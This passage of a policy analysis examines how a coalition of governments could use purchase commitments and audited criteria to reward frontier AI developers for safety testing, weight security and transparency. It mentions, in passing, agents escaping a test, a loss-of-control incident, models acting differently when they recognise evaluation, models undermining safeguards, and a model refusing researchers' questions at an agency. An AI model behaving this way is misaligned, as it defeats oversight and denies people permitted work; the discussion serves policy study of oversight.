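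The delay may cost less than this if assessors can test a model while the developer is still finishing it, or if customers wait, and more if customers move to a rival and stay there. A delay that applies to all the leading developers costs each of them less, since none can take customers from another by releasing first. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only together with the industry.

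Some developers would bear part of the cost anyway. According to the prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A coalition that required the same delay would have added nothing to Anthropic's costs.

A developer could also try to save money by meeting the criteria only in a separate product for governments. Anthropic already supplies the US government with a separate version of Claude, called ClaudeGov. Such a version might satisfy an agency worried about its own data, but it would not reduce the risks that the developer's other models pose to the public. The criteria would have to cover the whole company, which would make them more expensive to meet.

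### Several developers share one budget

The calculation so far assumes that a single developer wins the whole $2 billion. If several qualify and the coalition divides its purchases equally among them, each gets less but still spends $400 million on compliance. The last column shows the smallest top-up fund that would let all of them break even, assuming the fund is split equally.

| Qualifying suppliers | Profit for each | Shortfall for each | Top-up fund needed each year |
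|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000m | none | none |
| 2 | $500m | none | none |
| 3 | $333m | $67m | $200m |
| 4 | $250m | $150m | $600m |

A purchase condition would attract only two developers, which is a serious weakness because the coalition needs most of the leading developers to qualify. To attract four, the coalition would have to increase its spending by 30 per cent. Much of the extra money would go to developers that would have complied without it, because an open offer has to treat all developers alike.

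### Gains beyond the contract

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let US federal agencies use their chatbots for about $1 per agency for a year. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, arranged the deals. That price doesn't cover the cost of computing, so the developers must have expected something else in return, such as paid contracts after the first year or private customers who trust a product that the government uses.

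These deals are good evidence that developers value government customers for more than their revenue, but they do not show how much more. If serving an agency cost a developer $5 million in computing, the developer probably expected at least $5 million in later gains. If the normal price would have been $20 million, the developer did not necessarily give up $20 million, since the agency might have bought nothing at that price. Giving a product away for a year is also a much smaller commitment than changing how the company develops all its models.

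Very low prices also weaken the market test, as the small copayment did for vaccines.

The largest gain could come from private buyers copying the criteria. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies adopting AI, and that suppliers have had to offer unlimited indemnities, which cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. A company with these worries might well borrow a government's criteria instead of writing its own. If the criteria decided just 1 per cent of Anthropic's $67 billion in sales, or $670 million, they would affect about $335 million in profit, which is more than the whole profit from the coalition without the United States in the earlier example.

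Whether private buyers would copy the criteria is uncertain. Tomei and colleagues argue for using procurement in this way but do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public. Companies would tend to copy the parts that protect them, such as rules on their data, and leave out those that mainly protect other people.

Access to classified work may also be worth more than the fee. Anthropic's founders told investors that the company works with the US government and American allies in areas including cybersecurity and intelligence collection, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Few suppliers can do this work, so a developer that gains access should face less competition for the next contract. Allied governments could offer access to several such markets at once, though the value of that access is hard to estimate.

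### Why ordinary customers may pay too little

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much safety a developer's commercial customers will pay for. In his analysis, one developer sells several competing companies access to its AI model. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains over the fee with each company separately. The companies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost, so the developer gains from safety only through the higher fees it can charge for a safer model.

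Competition generally leads the companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer, however, may spend too little, because its work benefits every company and each pays only part of what it gains. The companies would be better off if they jointly paid for more safety, but they do not do so when they negotiate separately.

In the special case where the companies pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer invests about φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that is best for the industry. Here φ is the developer's share of the bargaining power, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well its safety training carries over to the companies' own tasks. If both are one half, the developer invests about a quarter of the best level.

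This is another case of the hold-up problem, which shrinks as the developer's bargaining power grows, as in the vaccine model. But a developer with strong bargaining power over one agency may still be unable to charge every customer for the full value of a safer model. Customers who negotiated as a coalition could make a joint payment that they don't make separately.

Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety level never reduces total investment in safety, but that a strict one lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market. If a purchase condition is too strict, the developer can stop selling to the coalition and keep its other customers. It would lose much less that way than by closing the business, so a government can demand less through a contract than through a law, unless it pays for the extra safety.

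Subsidies avoid the loss of profit, but the right recipient varies. A subsidy to the companies raises the total if they already do their own safety training, but if they leave it all to the developer, the subsidy has to go to the developer. The developer in the model also invests more under flat subscriptions than when it charges by use. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges, and a coalition could ask for a flat fee at little risk.

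The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. It covers ordinary errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy gives a reason to doubt that the market fully deals with these ordinary errors, even though customers themselves suffer from them. But his results have little bearing on theft or weapons, where safety mostly benefits people who buy nothing.

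### Whether the coalition would really refuse

A developer will also consider whether the coalition would refuse to buy its model if it didn't comply. If it puts the probability of refusal at p, it expects to lose only pmS by not complying. In the example with $1 billion of profit and $400 million of compliance costs, it complies only if p is above 40 per cent. Even a large government budget has little effect if the developer thinks officials will probably find an exemption.

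If the best model comes from a supplier that doesn't qualify, refusing it costs the government the extra savings it would have brought. Suppose that model would save agencies $3 billion a year, and the best model from a qualifying supplier would save $2.8 billion at the same price. Refusal then costs $200 million a year, which the coalition might accept to protect its criteria. But if the qualifying supplier's model would save only $1 billion, refusal costs $2 billion a year and agencies will press for an exception. With so few frontier developers, one can easily be far ahead in a field such as cyber defence, at least for a while.

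Agencies that already depend on a model will find it harder still to give up. Zapier, an automation company, asked 500 US executives what would happen if their main AI supplier cut off service the next day, and ITPro reports that 47 per cent of enterprises would stop functioning properly. The survey covered businesses, and Zapier has an interest in the subject, but government offices could easily end up in the same position. The coalition should therefore apply its criteria from the first contract and pay to keep a second supplier ready. Britain's purchase of model-switching software for its armed forces may do more to make a refusal to buy believable than a much larger purchase from one developer.

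A smaller penalty might also be more credible. When comparing bids, the coalition could add 20 per cent to the price offered by any non-qualifying supplier. Agencies could still buy a model that has no substitute, but non-qualifying suppliers would lose close contests. But a developer with a large enough lead would have no reason to change.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has shown it will exclude a leading AI developer, but it did so because it wanted fewer restrictions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Defense Department sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's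 demands. The next day, President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Freedom Bunker's account of Anthropic's prospectus says the department also suggested that it could force the company to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

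On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions and has won one case and lost the other.

A federal court in California struck down the first designation on 27 August. The law behind it covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system, and the judge found no such threat. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

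On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the supplier need not be hostile. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. It also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views on AI safety. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge believed that this law, too, required malicious intent.

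On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force unless a court or the department changes it.

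Anthropic kept its limits despite the threat of lost sales, even after a government with a large budget stopped buying from it. This is the best available evidence against the second premise. The company told investors that keeping the limits had cost it revenue, but by Mowshowitz's figures its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

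The case is an imperfect test, however, because Anthropic had taken a public stand and might have lost the trust of customers and staff by giving way. In the inequality, G was probably negative for the change that the department wanted. G would more likely be positive for a change that made Anthropic's models safer, so a smaller contract might be enough. The government's withdrawal was also incomplete, since Anthropic's founders wrote in October that they still worked with the federal government.

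The dispute also affected other government suppliers, because the department asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption to their work. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic said in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for more protection in their contracts. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning does not show that customers have left. A coalition could increase S considerably by applying its criteria to the models that contractors use in government work, but this would also impose costs on many firms that have no say in how a frontier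 developer behaves.

Governments have stronger ways to put pressure on developers than purchasing. In the summer of 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its top models, and the company could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. Such an order puts all of a model's sales at risk, whereas a purchase condition affects only sales to the government. It is also imprecise, and the analyst expected it to have a chilling effect on research.

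Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court in October to reconsider its ruling. They pointed out that the Defense Department had excluded Anthropic but was still interested in its model Claude Mythos, which has advanced cyber capabilities. They also warned that developers could not keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. Developers could reasonably fear the same from a coalition that included the United States. To reassure them, the coalition would have to state in its criteria that no member may disqualify a developer for limiting surveillance or autonomous weapons.

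## Purchase criteria for testing, security and transparency, and how to verify them

Anyone can check whether the criteria contain a sentence like that, but it is much harder to find out whether a developer has tested a model honestly or could stop a foreign spy from copying it. The coalition's payments would depend on both. The pneumococcal fund could rely on clinical trials and the WHO's existing approval procedure, whereas tests of frontier models are only a few years old and the developers hold most of the evidence.

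### What makes a criterion fit to pay on

A criterion is suitable for a purchase commitment if an outsider can observe whether the developer has met it, if it is hard to fake, and if meeting it makes some harm less likely. Many sensible requirements fail at least one of these tests. A coalition can easily see whether a developer has published a safety policy, but a developer can write a vague one in an afternoon. Careful staff probably reduce risk, but no outsider can measure how careful they are. A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model meets these tests better, because an auditor can inspect the system that enforces it, the developer would struggle to fake years of records, and a single dishonest employee would find it harder to steal the model.

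Faking compliance is usually much cheaper than complying. Suppose the coalition's business is worth $1 billion a year in profit and real compliance costs $400 million, as in the earlier example, while faking it costs $50 million. A developer that cheats saves $350 million. If being caught means losing the contract and nothing else, cheating pays unless the assessor has at least a 35 per cent chance of catching it. If the United States stays out, the business is worth only $300 million, and no developer will spend $400 million to comply. But cheating still pays if the assessor misses more than one cheat in six. A small contract with weak checks could therefore attract only developers that cheat.

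Purchase criteria can cover results, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request, or process, such as which tests the developer ran and what it published. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes a similar choice in American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. A rule requiring a fence around any site that stores dangerous chemicals is easy to enforce, but it makes little sense on an open university campus, where good locks on one building would do more. A rule that thieves must be unable to reach the chemicals would suit the campus too, but an official would then have to judge whether the locks are good enough. The study found no approach that was best everywhere, and there was too little public data to say which led to the best security.

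For AI, criteria based on results track harm more directly than criteria based on process. But results are harder to measure, and nobody wants to wait for the worst harms to happen. Process is easier to check, but a coalition that pays for it may pay for effort that achieves nothing. A purchase criterion therefore needs a pass mark as well as a test. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, but a system could meet that condition even if it did badly in the evaluation. Under the same plan, CAISI would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not block a release.

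### Three worked criteria

The table drafts one criterion of each kind. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Testing | Security | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The model and its safeguards refuse serious help with biological weapons | The developer protects the model against theft to RAND's level 3 | The developer discloses its training plans, test results and serious incidents, including incidents inside the company |
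| Evidence | Full logs of tests on the version for sale | A security plan and a staged break-in | Public reports, a confidential annex and interviews with staff |
| Assessor | A government institute | A government team, or an auditor that the coalition picks | An auditor that the coalition picks |
| Pass mark | No serious help in 3,000 attempts | The team fails to copy the model in eight weeks | No missing items, no false statements, and incidents reported within 72 hours |
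| How to pass without being safer | Block only the kinds of request that the test uses | Protect the systems in the test and keep weaker copies elsewhere | Avoid looking for problems, so that there is nothing to report |

The test uses 3,000 attempts because, if a model gives serious help once in every 1,000 attempts, that many will expose it about 95 per cent of the time. In general, n attempts without a failure show, with about 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that fails once in 100,000 attempts would still pass the test 97 times out of 100, and if people made a million attempts a year, it would give serious help about ten times.

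The calculation also depends on the test resembling real attacks. Attackers learn from each refusal and try something else, so the institute should let a few experts do the same and record how long they take to get past the safeguards. The pass mark could be, say, 200 hours of expert work, because probably no safeguard holds forever and requiring no failures at all might disqualify every developer. The institute would also have to keep its questions secret and replace them often, because a developer that knew them could block those questions without blocking much else.

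The security criterion concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model and remove its safeguards. Mitch and colleagues use a scale of five security levels from earlier RAND work. Level 3 is broadly meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and level 5 is meant to stop the most determined attacks by the most capable states.

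One proposed scheme would authorise developers to supply the federal government. A model would need protection up to level 3 to handle personnel records, level 4 for law enforcement data, and level 5 for secret intelligence. These tiers follow the sensitivity of the government's data, which is a poor guide for a coalition that wants to protect the public, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if the government only used it for personnel records. The coalition should set a single protection level for the weights of every frontier model it buys.

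Level 5 would be the safest choice, but *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) warns that it is technically and organisationally difficult. Developers would have to vet more staff and restrict access to hardware and software far more than they are used to. Level 3 is a more realistic start, although it would leave the models vulnerable to theft by the best-equipped attackers.

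The security criterion has to cover the systems on which the developer builds the model. American agencies already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues point out that this does not require developers to apply the full set of security controls to their own development systems. Someone trying to steal a model would therefore have good reason to target those systems instead of the cloud service.

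A test break-in is necessary because firms' own statements about their security have proved unreliable. The US Defense Department used to let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found some that had not even set up multifactor authentication, the extra login step common in online banking. Health care regulators also relied on self-assessment at first, and found widespread failures once they began auditing. Outside checks can fail too, as they did in the payment card industry, where some of the scanning tools used to check firms missed known weaknesses and firms with serious gaps received certificates.

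Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government's hackers, who already test defence contractors for free, could test AI developers. The hackers should choose their own target from a list of every place where the developer or a cloud provider keeps the model weights, so that the developer can't protect only the systems it expects them to attack. Even then, eight weeks without a successful theft would be weak evidence that the developer could stop a state willing to spend two years trying.

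For the transparency criterion, Belfield lists what a developer could disclose before training a frontier model. The list includes the dates of the training run, the computing power and data it will use, the capabilities the developer expects, and which outside teams will test the model and for how long. Developers could publish some of this and share the rest, such as security details, only with trusted governments. They already have this information, so providing it should take little effort.

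An assessor can also check the disclosures against one another. Suppose a developer says it will use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, just under the 10²⁶ at which Mitch and colleagues' illustrative rules would become strictest. It also says it will use 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40 per cent of its time on useful work, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶, more than three times the declared figure. There may be an innocent explanation, such as other work for the same chips, but the assessor would know to ask about the discrepancy.

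A developer that avoids looking for problems is harder to deal with, because it can truthfully report that it found no misbehaviour of a type it never searched for. The coalition could require searches for particular types of misbehaviour and give employees a protected way to contact the assessor directly.

### Criteria that only repeat the law

Several governments already require some of these measures. OpenAI describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as an emerging consensus, and proposes a federal law built on them. Its minimum requirements include evaluations of severe risks, published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection of unreleased weights, whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit. OpenAI does not say which state requires what, so some of these duties may apply in only one or two of the states. It also has a stake in the proposal,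 because it wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

The EU's AI Act already requires companies to provide information similar to Belfield's list. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the act. According to Tech Policy Press, the code sets out when a model needs an independent assessment.

Much of the transparency criterion would repeat duties in the state laws, which already require something close to publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents after release. A top-up for either would pay developers to obey the law. Reporting incidents that happen inside the company is the more useful part of the criterion. OpenAI's list covers incidents that involve "deployed models", which might leave out cases like the one in July, when its own agents escaped from a test.

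The other two criteria, security and testing, would add more to existing law. A legal duty to protect model weights requires less than a contract that specifies a security level and requires a team to test it by trying to break in. Similarly, a legal duty to evaluate a model for severe risks requires less than a contract under which the model must pass a test run by someone other than the developer.

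The coalition can sensibly repeat legal duties as purchase conditions, at no extra cost. The conditions would extend those duties to developers that the laws do not cover, and a developer that broke the law would lose sales as well as paying any fine. Government suppliers would also still have to meet these duties if Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker.

### Government institutes and private auditors

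The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are the obvious bodies to test for dangerous capabilities. Governments have classified knowledge about weapons and cyber attacks that private testers lack, and their institutes do not depend on developers for income. Both have tested models before release, but with the developers' agreement. CAISI's position was still uncertain in June 2026, when OpenAI urged policymakers to make it permanent by law, fund it properly and let it hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay.

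An institute can be independent of developers without being independent of its government. When a developer is in a dispute with one member government, as Anthropic is with the United States, the coalition could let an institute from another member country run the test.

Britain will also pay the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026 to develop ways of testing AI systems and to help companies develop and check assurance tools, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The new centre will help assessors more than it will replace them. The department awarded the contract without a competition because it saw no reasonable alternative supplier.

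Private auditors are better suited to the security and transparency criteria, which involve many documents, interviews and site visits. In the federal scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch, a developer would pick its auditor from an accredited list, much as cloud companies do now. Developers would soon learn which auditors were lenient, so the coalition should choose the auditor itself. A California law provides for a registry of private AI auditors, which could help the coalition find candidates, but being listed does not prove that an auditor can spot a dishonest test. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify assessors. Certification would be more useful if CAISI tested the assessors on a system with known faults, since the payment card scanners show what can happen when nobody checks an assessor's work.

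### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. If the evaluators get that access, they will see far more than a government institute that receives a finished model a few weeks before release.

In October Anthropic began giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The best documented is the one with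 Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describes the limits on Apollo's access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
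| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR has better terms than Apollo, which can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has chosen. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well but that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

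OpenAI's other agreements are also narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz says its role looks much like contract work.

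Some of Anthropic's evaluators also have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights after that review.

These arrangements are small for the task. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His firm stands to gain from more auditing, but his point is fair because six people who read internal reports and also design their own tests will have to leave a good deal unread.

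The bigger difficulty for a coalition is that none of these evaluators has a pass mark. They will publish findings about risks, and someone else will have to decide whether those findings qualify a developer for a contract. The developers also chose the evaluators and can presumably let the agreements lapse.

The coalition could adopt the useful part by requiring every supplier to give similar access to an assessor that the coalition chooses. This would be a process criterion, and access alone does not make a model safer. But it is easy to verify, since the assessor knows whether it has access, and it makes it harder for suppliers to fake compliance with other criteria. The coalition could also avoid some disputes over publication, because it needs to see the evidence but not to publish it. Officials with security clearance could read what a developer wants to keep from its competitors. If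 the developer refused even that, the coalition could treat the criterion as unmet.

### Who pays the assessor

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company. That is sensible, but a consultancy without shares can still lose a valuable partner if it reports something unwelcome.

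Financial auditors have faced the same temptation. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Anthropic has discussed arrangements in which nonprofits would pay for assessments with their own money. This would remove the temptation, but donations are unpredictable and probably too small to fund continuous assessment of every leading developer.

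In Tech Policy Press, Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to pay assessors. Each leading company would pay in perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they put at about $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors, so no assessor would depend on a developer's goodwill for its next job. Assessors would also have to move on after a set period with one developer.

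The pooled fund seems the best starting point, with two changes. Contributions would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assessment could stop paying. The coalition should therefore make contributing one of its purchase criteria. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to set up the fund. The companies could then influence the fund together even if none of them could do so alone, so the coalition should also have a say in who runs it.

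Rotation will be difficult for now because so few organisations can do the work. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The coalition could also pay for assessments directly. If it spent $2 billion a year on AI and set aside 1 per cent for assessment, it would have $20 million, or $5 million for each of four developers. Taxpayers would bear the cost, but the assessor would work for the people who rely on its findings. The pooled fund might collect $20 million from a single company, so direct payment makes most sense as a supplement to the fund, for example to repeat a few assessments as a check.

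Underfunding also creates problems. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators enforcing American health privacy rules fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was down to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used unapproved services instead. A coalition whose assessor was months behind would face the same pressure to make exceptions. But the coalition could examine each frontier developer closely, because there are only a handful of them, compared with more than a million organisations under the health privacy rules.

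OpenAI suggests a legal deadline for CAISI's tests, after which a developer could release its model without penalty. Developers need protection from endless delay, but one that expected to fail could hand over its evidence slowly and wait for the deadline. The coalition should count its deadline from the day the assessor has everything it needs, and a late assessment should lead to a short provisional approval instead of a pass.

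### What changes after the test

Developers keep updating an AI model after its release, whereas a batch of vaccine stays as it was when the laboratory tested it. Agencies also connect the model to email, databases and other software that the assessor never saw. The developer's staff may have been using the model for months before it went on sale. Tests become outdated as models improve, and a test that every model passes no longer helps a buyer distinguish between them. Joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

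Mitch and colleagues suggest authorising a developer for a fixed period, such as two years, with a new assessment after any major update. A developer could avoid reassessment by making a long series of minor updates. To prevent that, the assessor should compare each new version with the last version it tested, rather than with the previous release.

New uses are harder to cover. OpenAI rightly wants evaluators to test a system, including its safeguards, as agencies will use it, but no central assessor could test every combination of a model with an agency's own software. The assessor could certify a model for certain kinds of use, such as drafting documents without access to other systems, and leave each agency to test more ambitious uses.

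To check for dangers that arise inside the company, the coalition would need assessors with continuous access. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their safeguards, whether demanding tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessors could not answer all of these questions by testing only the finished product. But continuous access began only in the autumn of 2026, most of OpenAI's agreements last weeks or months, and the approach is still unproven.

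Incident reporting is much better established. Nuclear plant operators and health care providers already have to report certain failures, and Mitch and colleagues suggest that AI developers report serious security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. This depends on the developer noticing the incident and being willing to admit it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI and alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a developer lost its contract whenever it reported an incident, it would report fewer. The coalition should reserve its heaviest penalty for concealing an incident or failing to fix its cause.

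The third premise is strongest for security and disclosure, where an assessor can try to break in, inspect records and question staff. It is weaker for a model's behaviour, because even a good test covers one version in a limited set of situations. Such a test is probably enough for a purchase condition, which can exclude suppliers with obvious failings. A large top-up needs better evidence, because a bigger reward makes cheating more attractive.

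Hardware-based verification might eventually provide some of that evidence. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, describes adding a small second processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could prove how much computing power went into training a model, or that a particular model had passed a particular test. The buyer could check this proof without seeing the model. An agency could then be much more confident that it was using the version the assessor had tested, though it would still have to trust that the test was a good one.

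This technology is a long way from use. IFP, which supports the idea, estimates that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could produce a mature prototype, which chip makers would then have to build into their products. Software that produces similar proofs with mathematics alone still takes far too much computation for large models. IFP expects companies to develop the hardware too slowly by themselves and proposes public push funding for the prototype. Chip makers have little reason to add the finished device before a large customer asks for it, so an AMC could follow, with the coalition promising to pay more for computing on chips that contain it.

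## Changing the criteria without breaking the commitment

A chip maker would need several years to design and sell a chip with such a processor and would want the coalition's terms to stay the same throughout. An AMC works because the buyer cannot change the terms once a firm has invested. But requirements for AI go out of date quickly. Criteria written in 2024 would probably have covered little about agents breaking out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and a coalition still using them would be paying for protection against the wrong dangers.

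### What expected tightening does to an investment

Suppose a developer has to spend 60 now to meet the criteria, and selling to the coalition then brings in 30 a year for three years. If the criteria stay the same, it gains 30. Now suppose that before the second year, and again before the third, there is a chance q that the coalition tightens the criteria and the developer loses its place for good. Its expected income is

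30 × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)²].

| Chance of tightening each year | Expected income | Gain after spending 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 30 |
| 20% | 73 | 13 |
| 40% | 59 | −1 |
| 60% | 47 | −13 |

The developer stays out once it puts the yearly chance above about 38 per cent, even if the coalition never changes a word.

In practice, a developer can usually spend more to qualify again. If the coalition is certain to tighten the criteria both times but each change costs only 10 to meet, the developer spends 80 in all and still gains 10. If each change costs 20, it loses 10. Small, regular revisions can therefore discourage developers less than the fear of one large revision.

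The criteria also differ in how much a developer has to invest up front. New test questions cost the developer almost nothing, and the institute has to replace old ones often anyway. Protection against theft can require new buildings, different hardware and vetted staff, which take years to pay off. The coalition can revise its tests freely if it keeps the required security level steady for longer.

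### Who could change the vaccine profile

The pneumococcal fund avoided the problem because Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) did not allow the profile to become stricter. It let the Independent Assessment Committee change the profile only if the committee found that no manufacturer could develop a qualifying vaccine before the offer closed. The offer would close by the end of 2020 unless Gavi and the World Bank extended it. The committee could open an inquiry, but the WHO would propose any new wording.

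Firms that had already invested had other protections. Their supply contracts lasted at least ten years. If a change in law or regulation made the vaccine much more expensive to produce, a firm could show the committee its costs and ask for a higher long-term price. GAVI and the World Bank also promised that, while the offer was open, they would not buy pneumococcal vaccine for the same countries on terms more generous to manufacturers, so a firm had no reason to wait for a better deal.

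On paper, these protections had gaps. GAVI's *Advance Market Commitment Procedures Memorandum* (2011) required each firm to accept that the committee might reject its vaccine even if the vaccine met the conditions. A rejected firm could apply again but could not appeal. GAVI and the World Bank could also amend the offer after consulting the donors, and the amendment clause did not require the manufacturers' consent. They amended it in March 2011 and excused each other for having acted on the new terms since July 2010. They could apparently have tightened the profile in the same way, though doing so after GSK and Pfizer had signed would have badly damaged GAVI's reputation.

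A supplier can also face new demands even when the written profile stays the same, as GSK found when the WHO asked for a field study of its vials. The company told Dalberg that predictable regulatory decisions are important for long-term commitments. Dalberg advises finding out which terms matter most to suppliers, settling those early and leaving the others open. It also suggests a review where firms can ask about unclear requirements before they invest. An AI developer could use such a review to find out whether a data centre would meet the security criterion before building it.

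The vaccine fund's main rule does not suit AI. A more capable AI model may need stronger safeguards than the one before it, whereas a better vaccine does not make pneumococcus much more dangerous. The coalition would therefore mostly need to tighten its criteria, which the vaccine fund has never done.

### Japan's moving target

Japan has much more experience of raising standards. It introduced energy efficiency standards in 1980, but officials seldom revised them and mostly negotiated them with industry. The Top Runner programme replaced this approach in 1999.

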